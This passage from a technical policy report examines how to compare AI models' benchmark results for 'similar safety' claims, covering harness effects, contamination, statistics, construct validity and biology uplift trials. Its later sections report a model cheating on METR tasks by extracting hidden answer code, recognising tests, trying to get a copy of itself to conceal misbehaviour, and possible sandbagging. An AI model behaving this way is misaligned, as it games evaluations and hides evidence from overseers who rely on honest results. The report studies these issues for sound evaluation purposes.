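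The same problem affects programming benchmarks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analysed the SWE-bench leaderboard and found that the scores of a single model in different harnesses had a median range of 15.6 points, compared with 12.0 points for different models in a single harness. The choice of harness does not explain all of the 15.6 points, since repeat submissions of the same model and harness on different dates had a median range of 5.4 points.

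Small tests make it especially easy to mistake noise for a harness effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks fell from 67% to 40% when only the harness changed. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 73% to 87% in an identical rerun. An evaluator therefore needs repeated runs in each harness before attributing a change in score to the harness.

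### When a harness changes the comparison

A harness that raises or lowers both models' scores by the same amount leaves the difference between them unchanged. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) cites results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness built for software tasks and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Sonnet's lead stayed at 22. OpenAI's o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, about 14 more than the other two. Statisticians call such an unequal effect an *interaction*. Here, the 14-point difference is only seven of the 50 tasks, so chance could explain much of it.

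Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how far more items can compensate for interactions. They define the reliability of a ranking as the share of the variation in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. With *n* items and *h* harnesses, it is

reliability = *V*_M / (*V*_M + *V*_MH/*h* + *V*_MI/*n* + *V*_R/(*nh*))

Here *V*_M is the variance in the models' lasting ability. *V*_MH is the variance due to some models suiting some harnesses better than others, and *V*_MI is the equivalent for items. *V*_R is the remaining variance. As *n* grows, the terms divided by *n* approach zero, but *V*_MH/*h* remains, so reliability cannot exceed *V*_M/(*V*_M + *V*_MH/*h*). If *V*_M and *V*_MH are equal and the evaluator uses two harnesses, this limit is 0.67.

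On nine agent benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and an unlimited number of test items would have raised it by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, reliability would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of fixed model-harness pairs were far more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. The estimates for individual benchmarks are rough because six of the nine had results from only two harnesses.

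*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives two reasons why rankings may still be stable when the harness changes. It is hard to build a harness that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one, and harnesses tuned to one family of models may be a minority. *Coding Agents Have Converged* appears to support this, because the sum of a model effect and a harness effect explained 98.9% of the variation in a set of SWE-bench scores. But that analysis fitted 16 free parameters to 20 scores, so a close fit was almost inevitable. The stability argument is also least relevant to a claim that two models are similarly safe, because the models are then likely to be close.

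### Memory, time limits and blocked tasks

Computing resources alone can change an agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six resource settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the recommended limits strictly enforced.

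Up to about three times the recommended level, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but success hardly changed, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4 points, so the extra memory was making the tasks easier. On one task, some models begin by installing large software packages and run out of memory, while others write the mathematics themselves and need much less. A strict limit therefore favours the second approach, and changing the limit can change which model does best.

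The size of the effect varies between benchmarks. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing both time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 added 5 to 10 points, mostly on a few tasks that kept timing out. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test configurations are documented and matched. Many of the examples above have gaps below 3 points.

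Terminal-Bench's maintainers adopted Anthropic's approach for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with generous resources and then chose resource limits that did not affect the scores. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, although it did not measure this. An evaluator can cancel out such variation by alternating runs of the candidate and reference models on the same machines.

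A safety filter can also change which tasks a model is scored on. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026) tests whether agents can improve the software that trains and runs AI models. Anthropic's filter stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on 10 of the 20 tasks, so the model's averages cover only the other 10. Comparing these averages with another model's averages over all 20 tasks would be misleading. Comparing the models on only the 10 completed tasks is fairer, but in a test of dangerous capabilities the blocked tasks may matter most.

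### Identical conditions or each model's best

Evaluators disagree about what a fair comparison requires. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness as a consistent way to compare models from different providers. OpenAI recommends tests that use the settings in its own products, because developers train the models to work with those settings. Zhang and colleagues accept either using a single harness for every model or testing every model with every harness, provided the evaluator discloses the details.

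*Best Practice* resolves part of the dispute. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, wrote this 2026 guidance for outside evaluators. It recommends always using the same scoring rules and graders for all models. Whether prompts and settings should also be the same depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If the goal is to find out what a model can do, a prompt that works badly for that model reveals little about its abilities.

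The Code's elicitation requirement suggests testing each model under its best conditions, since testers must at least match what a likely misuser could do. The Future of Life Institute looked for evidence of such elicitation in eight developers' documentation for their 2025 models. It found descriptions of elicitation methods from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but no mention of them from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. The three developers' methods also differed. For example, OpenAI gave its model 12 attempts at hacking challenges, while Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 in its cybersecurity tests.

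For classification, Hobbhahn and colleagues instead suggest giving every agent the same basic tools for running commands, writing Python and editing files, because the regulator needs only relative differences, not the highest possible scores. This is cheaper and harder to manipulate, but it assumes that the shared tools suit all models about equally well.

The right choice depends on the legal question:

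- For a claim of similar safety, each model should run in its best conditions, because an attacker will adapt the tools to the model. The evaluator should spend the same time and money on eliciting each one.
- To find out whether fine-tuning has changed a model, the two versions should run in identical conditions, so that the modification is the only difference.
- To compare a candidate with the most advanced models, the evaluator must at least avoid mixing conditions. A candidate scoring 70% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness would be 30 points behind Astra's score with the Provider Adapter but 7 points ahead of Astra's score with the Standard harness.

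Elicitation can also inflate a score if the evaluator repeatedly adjusts the prompt to improve results on the same items used for the final score. The network's guidance calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends setting aside a few items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. On a 500-item benchmark, that leaves about 125 items for the comparison and raises the standard error from 2 points to 4. The guidance treats these shares as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a large benchmark can tune on a smaller share.

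### Items the model has seen before

*Contamination* occurs when test items or their answers are in a model's training data. A provider can search its training data for copies, but a search for exact text misses translations and paraphrases. An outside evaluator can check whether the model completes an item word for word from its first few words. If it does, that is strong evidence that the item was in the training data, but a model may have learned from an item without being able to reproduce it.

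The most useful way to check a comparison is to test both models on fresh items of the same kind and difficulty. Suppose the candidate scores 80% and the reference 74% on 500 public items, but both score 70% on 500 fresh ones. The candidate's 6-point lead disappears on the fresh items. If the models disagree on 15% of each set, the standard error of this change in the lead is about 2.4 points, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 100 fresh items, the standard error would be 4.2 points, and the change could easily be due to chance.

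Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the semi-private set with the official harness, but the public games may be easier. Comparing two models on both sets is more informative than looking at one model alone because it removes that problem, as long as the difference in difficulty affects both models equally.

A model can also find answers during the test. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, reran SWE-bench Multilingual in a stricter harness that hid the projects' later history and blocked most internet access. This lowered the score by an estimated 9.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8 but less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 were the reference and Opus 4.8 the candidate, the ordinary harness would have exaggerated the candidate's gain by more than 8 points. Cursor uses the result to argue for private benchmarks such as its own, so an independent replication would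 be valuable.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme of blind tests that NIST launched in July 2026. Researchers contribute datasets that model developers can't see, developers volunteer their models, and NIST scores every model in the same way. The programme starts with models that process both images and text, and with tasks in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST plans four phases and will accept only a few outside models and tasks at first. It warns that results on so few datasets may not predict performance elsewhere.

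AITE prevents providers from training on the test items in advance, but it doesn't yet offer tests for most of the risks in the Code. Secret items also lose their value if a provider records them while its servers run the test, so the Commission's power to make a provider switch off such logging could be as important as keeping the items secret beforehand.

### Three readings of one time horizon

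Some models score well by breaking the rules of the test. METR (2026) counts an attempt as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a prohibited strategy. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's result depends on how METR treats such attempts.

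| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the suite's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Sol would be far ahead of both at more than 270 hours. METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

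Every way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated can mislead. Counting them as failures underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting cheating attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do, although in a cybersecurity test, breaking into the scoring system may itself demonstrate the dangerous skill being tested.

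The best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks with both models. If that is impossible, the evaluator should report all three results and accept a claim of similar safety only if it holds under each. The International Network suggests using language models to scan transcripts for cheating and checking their output against human labels. Like any grader, such a scanner may have different error rates for the two models.

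### Models that recognise a test

Every test of behaviour relies on the model behaving in the evaluation as it would in use. This condition fails if the model recognises the test and acts differently. METR observed that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation, including reasoning about the evaluation environment, but METR's post does not report how often this occurred. The International Network recommends reporting such written reasoning alongside the score. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without writing about it, and that measuring this is still an open research problem.

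Differences in how often models recognise tests can distort a comparison between them. Suppose two models both misbehave in 5% of runs when they don't recognise a test and never when they do. If the candidate recognises 60% of the tests and the reference 20%, their measured rates will be 2% and 4%. The candidate will appear to misbehave half as often, although the two are equally dangerous in use. More runs would not correct this error and would make the evaluator more confident of the wrong conclusion.

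A zero-failure result is also weaker evidence if the model recognised some of the tests. If it recognised half of 300 tests, only 150 runs are informative, and the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 2%. If it recognised all of them, the result provides no bound.

A candidate with a lower measured rate of misbehaviour than its reference is not necessarily safer. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, which might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Comparing each model's test results with monitoring data from real use would help, but before the candidate's release such data may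 exist only for the reference.

A model might deliberately underperform on capability tests. Warning signs include failing easy items while passing harder ones, and scoring far below what its other results predict. A bad prompt or a faulty harness can produce the same pattern. The evaluator can investigate by fine-tuning the model on separate examples of the task. A large gain after little training suggests that the model already had the ability, but it doesn't establish that the model was hiding it.

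### Providers that want a low score

Contamination and cheating usually raise scores, but a provider contesting the presumption of high-impact capabilities benefits from a low score. According to Hobbhahn and colleagues, a provider could get one by making the model worse at the benchmarks or by testing it without trying to bring out its full ability. They would ban providers from training on the test items, whether to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to expose violations. They expect detailed instructions to prevent the second method on question-and-answer tests but think it would be easier to use undetected on agent tests.

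They also argue that a low score would damage the provider's reputation with customers. This deterrent is weak if the provider can advertise a score from its own harness and give the regulator a score from a generic one. Both claims would be true, as with Astra's 62.7% and 99.9%. The AI Office could require a provider to submit every score it has measured or published for the model, along with the test conditions for each.

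Under the proposal, the regulator could override the provider's score only by using the methods the provider claimed to have used. If a provider openly chose a weak method, the regulator could not use a stronger one to correct the score. It would be better to let the regulator use any method that meets the Code's standard for elicitation.

The reference model's published score can also be unreliable. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI changed five figures after publishing its launch post for Astra. One change raised Sol's ExploitBench score from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the new score reflects a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. If Sol were the reference, that edit would let a candidate score 6 percentage points higher before exceeding it. A provider should therefore rerun the reference model instead of copying its score from an announcement.

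### Stating this uncertainty beside the interval

A confidence interval does not include these effects unless the evaluator varied the conditions. The most direct way to include them is to run a *sensitivity analysis*, which repeats the comparison under every plausible combination of conditions. In the next example, each difference has a standard error of 1.0 point and the margin is 3 points.

| Harness and limits | Reference | Candidate | Difference | Upper bound | Passes? |
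|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared harness, strict limits | 41% | 40% | −1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Shared harness, generous limits | 45% | 46% | +1 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Provider's harness, strict limits | 48% | 50% | +2 | 3.6 | No |
| Provider's harness, generous limits | 52% | 57% | +5 | 6.6 | No |

The average difference is only 1.75 points, and its upper bound could be as low as 2.6, so a provider that reported the average might pass. But an attacker can choose the harness and the limits, so the candidate should have to pass in every row that an attacker could reproduce. As with a claim about several benchmarks, this requirement needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The provider should list the combinations in its plan before testing, because it could otherwise leave out the unfavourable ones.

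When a full grid is too expensive, the evaluator can set a bound on the possible bias and add it to the upper limit of the interval. Suppose the provider tested only the second row, and earlier tests of similar models suggest that a change of harness could shift the difference by up to 2 points. The upper limit then rises from 2.6 to 4.6 and the claim fails. If several biases are possible, the evaluator should add their bounds, since there is usually no reason to assume that the biases cancel. Only the part of an effect that differs between the models counts towards the bound.

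The evaluator can also report how large a bias would reverse the verdict. In the second row, a bias of only 0.4 points would do so, much less than the effects Anthropic measured when it changed the memory limits.

This approach also works for test recognition, which no one can switch off. Suppose the candidate misbehaves in 2% of tests and the reference in 4%, and neither misbehaves when it recognises a test. The candidate's true rate could then be higher than the reference's only if the candidate recognised more than half of its tests. If the candidate's transcripts mention a test in 40% of runs, the claim of similar safety is fragile, because the candidate may have recognised other tests without writing it down.

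## What a score difference says about risk

Suppose a comparison has passed every check so far, and the candidate really does score 5 points higher than the reference on a virology benchmark. The candidate is more dangerous only if the benchmark tests something that attackers need and lack, and if a 5-point gain changes what they can do. Benchmark results alone cannot establish either. They are also not enough to establish compliance, because the benchmark condition is only one of three that the Code sets for a "similarly safe" model. A candidate can meet that condition and still not qualify because the provider foresees a new way for harm to occur.

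### What a benchmark measures

*Construct validity* is the degree to which an evaluation measures what its makers claim it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes several kinds of evidence for construct validity, and the next table applies them to a virology benchmark.

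| Kind of validity | What an evaluator would check |
|---|---|
| Face | Whether virologists think it looks like a test of practical virology |
| Content | Whether the questions cover all the important skills |
| Ecological | Whether the tasks resemble work in a real laboratory |
| Predictive | Whether people helped by higher-scoring models later succeed more often |
| Convergent | Whether the scores agree with those on other virology tests |
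| Discriminant | Whether the scores differ from those on tests of something else, such as general reasoning |

Predictive validity matters most to a regulator, but it takes a lot of work to establish because someone has to measure the outcome as well as the score.

The review by Bean and colleagues, led from the Oxford Internet Institute, started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. From these, 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about how the benchmark defines its subject, selects tasks and scores answers, and what its makers claim for it.

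Only 16.0% of the papers, or about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect (a kappa of 0.52), so the figures that depend on judgement are rough. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, so it probably misses many tests of dangerous capabilities.

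Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested convergent and discriminant validity. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems, and compared how the others ranked the models. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently, and some correlations were close to zero or negative. If scores follow a bell curve, even two benchmarks with a rank correlation of 0.3 would rank about 40% of model pairs in opposite order on safety.

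Some benchmarks may measure the wrong thing. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, includes questions such as which of two people is strong when the text mentions only that they go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy was more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other bias benchmarks. A candidate could therefore score better on BBQ by reasoning better, without becoming less biased.

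In a subset of benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations don't prove that a safety benchmark is badly made, because a word like "bias" covers several distinct problems. Even so, a provider can change the result of a comparison under the Code by choosing a different benchmark with the same label, so the AI Office should ask why the provider chose the benchmark it used.

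### The Code's risks and the usual benchmarks

Even a valid benchmark helps assess a risk only if it measures that risk. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well six public benchmarks cover the risks in the Code in *Bench-2-CoP*. They used 194,955 questions from MMLU, BBQ, BIG-Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts). The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each question with the capabilities and propensities it tests, from a list of 22 based on the Code. The researchers then decided which of the 22 contribute to each of the four risks.

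| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of such weapons |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading human oversight |

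The 88.2% is misleading. It includes every question labelled as a test of hallucination, and most of those are ordinary exam questions on which a wrong answer counts as a hallucination. It also counts questions with two relevant labels twice. The 642 questions about manipulation itself are 0.3% of the total, so this risk is covered about as thinly as the other three.

The small counts are uncertain too. Prandi and colleagues checked the classifier against expert labels on 597 questions and found good agreement (kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities). But if only 17 questions in the collection concern weapons, a sample of 597 would contain 0.05 of them on average, so the check could hardly show whether the classifier misses such questions. Even if the experts found none in the sample, the collection could still contain up to about 1,000 by the rule of three. MMLU has at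 least 100 questions on virology, yet the classifier counted only 16 on weapons in the entire benchmark. Most of the virology questions may be too general to help an attacker, but the count depends on which questions one considers too general.

The choice of questions also affects the percentages. Prandi and colleagues count 115,700 questions in MMLU, although its test set has 14,042. Their total matches the full MMLU download, which includes almost 100,000 auxiliary training questions that evaluators don't normally score. They also left out specialised tests, although their survey of developers' documents found that OpenAI and Anthropic use biology tests from SecureBio. The study is good evidence that these six benchmarks can't support a provider's claim of similar safety, but it doesn't show that no suitable benchmarks exist.

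### A capability trigger and a safety trigger

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another external study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes classifying models with a "dual trigger" that combines a capability score with safety benchmarks that test for harmful behaviour. Vanschoren, who also co-wrote the capability formula discussed earlier, argues that high capability is not the same as high risk, because a model below the frontier may still readily help with a cyberattack.

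To limit the cost, testing would have two tiers. Every general-purpose model would undergo inexpensive capability tests and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a capability threshold, and those meant for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, would also undergo detailed safety tests for each risk. The safety benchmarks would be revised every six months, as proposed for the capability benchmarks.

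The study doesn't make clear whether a model must meet both triggers or only one. If it must meet both, a very capable model that refuses harmful requests would escape classification, although the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. If one is enough, a weak model that often fails to refuse such requests could face duties that the Act intends for the most advanced models. The second reading fits the study's argument better, but a regulator would then need to set a minimum capability level for the safety trigger.

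The proposal's first tier would also screen every model for two risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, whose benchmarks Vanschoren describes as being at an early stage, though Vanschoren considers those for cybersecurity fairly mature. Desai and colleagues found only weak agreement among safety benchmarks, so the same model could set off the safety trigger on one benchmark and not on another.

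### Why equal gaps can mean unequal risks

Even on a valid benchmark, a 10-point gain can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and a model's benchmark score, *p*, is its chance of getting an attacker through each step. With one attempt per step, the chance of completing the attack is *p*¹⁰. With three attempts per step, it is (1 − (1 − *p*)³)¹⁰.

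| Rise in the score | Chance of completing the attack, one attempt per step | Chance with three attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 0.1% to 0.6% | 26% to 52% |
| 60% to 70% | 0.6% to 2.8% | 52% to 76% |
| 70% to 80% | 2.8% to 11% | 76% to 92% |
| 80% to 90% | 11% to 35% | 92% to 99% |

With one attempt per step, the last 10 points add almost 50 times as much risk as the first 10, but with three attempts they add only about a quarter as much as the first 10. Risk therefore jumps in a particular range of scores. Where that range falls depends on the attacker's circumstances, and comparing two scores does not reveal it. A 3-point margin that is harmless when the reference is far from the range may be much too generous when the reference is at the edge of it.

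Some researchers ask experts to estimate how scores relate to risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) reports a workshop in which specialists converted scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, into probabilities for a step in a cyberattack. It describes the result as a preliminary demonstration. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) replaces the specialists with a language model that plays several experts, and averages their estimates. The checks on that method include whether the estimates rise with the difficulty of the benchmark task and whether their trends resemble those of human groups. Estimates that pass these checks would move in the right direction but could still all be ten times too high.

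### Novices in a laboratory

The best way to learn what a score means is to measure what people achieve with the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 of them worked with the internet alone, and 77 also had language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants received a list of goals but no protocols. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks in producing a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and making a virus of a type common in gene therapy.

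Four people in the language model group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Language models could therefore have done anything from cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If a regulator had set a doubling as the margin, this trial would not have ruled it out.

The trial had low power because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. At the 6.6% rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to a rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

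The results differ somewhat for partial progress, where the language model group generally did better. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group (p = 0.059), and the completion rate was higher at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Some benefit is likely, but its size is unclear.

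Benchmarks had suggested a much larger effect. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in a METR post (2026) that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with similar models did far better on biology tests taken at a computer. The laboratory and computer results may differ because text conveys some skills badly. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. If a lack of manual skill holds attackers back, a candidate's 5-point lead on written questions may add little risk.

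That conclusion may not last. The trial began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and added GPT-5 only for the last few weeks. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index, while the leading models of summer 2026 score above 160. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case even for 2025, since better tools and more practice could have made the same models more useful. The trial also supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and it didn't examine help for trained scientists.

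Using such a trial to compare a candidate with a reference would be even harder, because it would need about 430 people per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing success rates of 5% and 10%. Righetti puts the cost of the 153-person trial at $1.9 million and writes that it took a team of four more than a year, while AI companies have days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, and using the benchmarks for each model in between. He limits this proposal to releases that a company can reverse, which excludes models with downloadable parameters. A trial could be smaller if it counted the steps people complete instead of only full success.

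Laboratory success is only a proxy for harm. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists about the risk of a large disease outbreak caused by people in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices with language models succeeded in a future trial, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. A fivefold rise in success roughly doubled the estimated risk. The medians rise quite steadily, but there could still be a threshold above which risk jumps, because the median would also rise smoothly if each forecaster expected the jump at a different success rate.

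These estimates deserve little weight in a legal decision. The middle half of the initial forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The same group had also expected 27% of the novices with language models to succeed in the original trial.

### "No worse than the last model"

Because the link between scores and harm is so uncertain, one position is that relative tests are the most reliable safety evidence available. Errors that affect both models equally, such as those from a faulty answer key or a poorly designed test harness, cancel out in the comparison. Nobody knows the score at which a model becomes dangerous, as an absolute limit would require, but a relative limit requires only a reference model whose risk is acceptable. If that model is already on the market, its provider has records of how people use it.

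One objection to a relative test is that it inherits every flaw in the reference. If testers failed to bring out the reference's full ability, or the benchmark misses the danger, the candidate passes for the same reason the reference did. The reference's clean record on the market is only weak evidence that rare disasters are unlikely. By the rule of three, one year without a catastrophe rules out only rates above about three a year. Risk can also grow while the model stays the same, as more people use it and build better tools around it.

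Relative tests also permit drift, the biocreep described earlier. The next table shows how this drift could raise risk if the assessed reference scores 60% and each of five successors adds the full 3 points the margin allows. The last column uses the ten-step attack with one attempt per step.

| Model | Score | Rise since the reference | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | – | 0.6% |
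| First successor | 63% | 3 points | 1.0% |
| Second | 66% | 6 points | 1.6% |
| Third | 69% | 9 points | 2.4% |
| Fourth | 72% | 12 points | 3.7% |
| Fifth | 75% | 15 points | 5.6% |

By the fifth successor, the score has risen by 15 points and the risk ninefold.

How likely this is depends on the statistical test. A model exactly at the margin has a 5% chance of passing a non-inferiority test, so the chance that all five pass independent tests is about 1 in 3 million. If a finding of "no significant difference" is enough to pass, the chance that all five pass is 14% with 500 items and 54% with 125. A non-inferiority test still allows slower drift. With 8,000 items, a model 1.5 points above its predecessor passes 91% of the time, and five such models in a row all pass 63% of the time, for a total rise of 7.5 points.

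The Code requires a full risk assessment of newer references, but this won't stop the drift if a model can pass mainly because it resembles the last one. The provider should therefore assess risk in absolute terms, with some triggers that don't depend on any reference, such as the first time a model completes a simulated attack from start to finish. Keeping the same assessed reference throughout would end the drift in the example early, because the second successor would already be 6 points above it and would almost certainly fail a large enough test. The provider would then have to assess that model in full before using it as a new reference.

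## Reporting a comparison and reviewing one

The AI Office can check a provider's claim of similar safety only if the Model Report contains enough data to repeat the calculation and enough detail for someone else to rerun the test.

### What the report should contain

| Entry | Errors it helps a reviewer find |
|---|---|
| The claim, the null hypothesis, and the margin with its reasons | A finding of "no significant difference" passed off as similarity |
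| The dated plan and every departure from it | A benchmark, margin or test chosen after seeing the scores |
| Exact model versions, test dates, and who served each model | A different or faulty copy of a model |
| Each model's result on each item in each run | Wrong standard errors, ignored pairing or grouping |
| Harness, prompts, reasoning effort, and token and time limits | Conditions that favour one model |
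| Settings tried and discarded for each model | Unequal elicitation, or tuning on the final items |
| Crashes, refusals, time-outs and removed items, counted per model | Missing results that hide a difference |
| The grader's error rates for each model | Unequal grading |
| Transcripts | Cheating, broken items, signs that a model recognised the test |
| An interval for the difference, and the sources of variation it includes | Error bars that leave out the choice of items |
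| Analysis code | A misspecified statistical model |
| Results for a third, clearly stronger model | A test too weak to detect a difference |

Item-level results are the most useful thing to report, because a reviewer who has them can try another test, group the items differently or drop faulty ones. The provider can identify items by number to avoid revealing dangerous or secret questions. Without item-level results, a reviewer can still repeat McNemar's test if the provider reports how many items only the candidate solved and how many only the reference solved.

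Excluding items can change the measured difference between two models. Suppose both models solve 70% of 400 easy items, while the candidate solves 40% of 100 hard ones and the reference solves 10%. The candidate leads by 6 points. If the candidate crashes on half of the hard items and the evaluator drops those items for both models, the lead shrinks to 3.3 points. To spot this, a reviewer needs to know which items are missing, not just how many.

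A provider can report the main result in a few lines. For the earlier test with 2,000 items, the provider would report that the candidate scored 1.0 point higher, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 2.6 points, and that the margin, fixed before testing, was 3 points. It would add that the bound accounts for the choice of items and variation between runs, but not for a change of harness.

### Existing guidance

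Two documents from 2026, both voluntary, cover many of these entries. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft AI 800-2 in January, with comments open until 31 March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance in July that builds on that draft. Princeton University's comment describes many of the draft's practices in detail.

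| | NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | International Network |
|---|---|---|
| Main users | Technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators | Outside evaluators |
| Tests covered | Automated benchmarks for language models and agents | Existing automated tests, mostly of capabilities |
| Uncertainty | Analysis of variation between runs and between items | Standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals |
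| Sample size | Runs per item, weighed against cost | Several runs per item, and a power analysis where possible |
| Records | Item-level results to consider sharing; transcripts as an emerging practice | Full logs for the model and the grader, code version and all settings |

The International Network also calls preregistration best practice, which it defines as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even drafting reports of the results, before evaluators start work on the model. It recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run, which would help a reviewer notice if a provider presented its best trial run as the final test.

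The network's guidance leaves out tests of safeguards, propensity tests, expert assessments and trials with human participants, and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to agents. Much of the evidence on the four risks in the Code therefore falls outside the guidance. NIST has begun to address human trials in a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is the extra help people get from a model.

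The network also excludes the interpretation of results, and neither document appears to explain how to set a margin or who bears the burden of proof. Two evaluators could therefore follow all the advice and still disagree about whether an upper bound of 4.3 points is acceptable.

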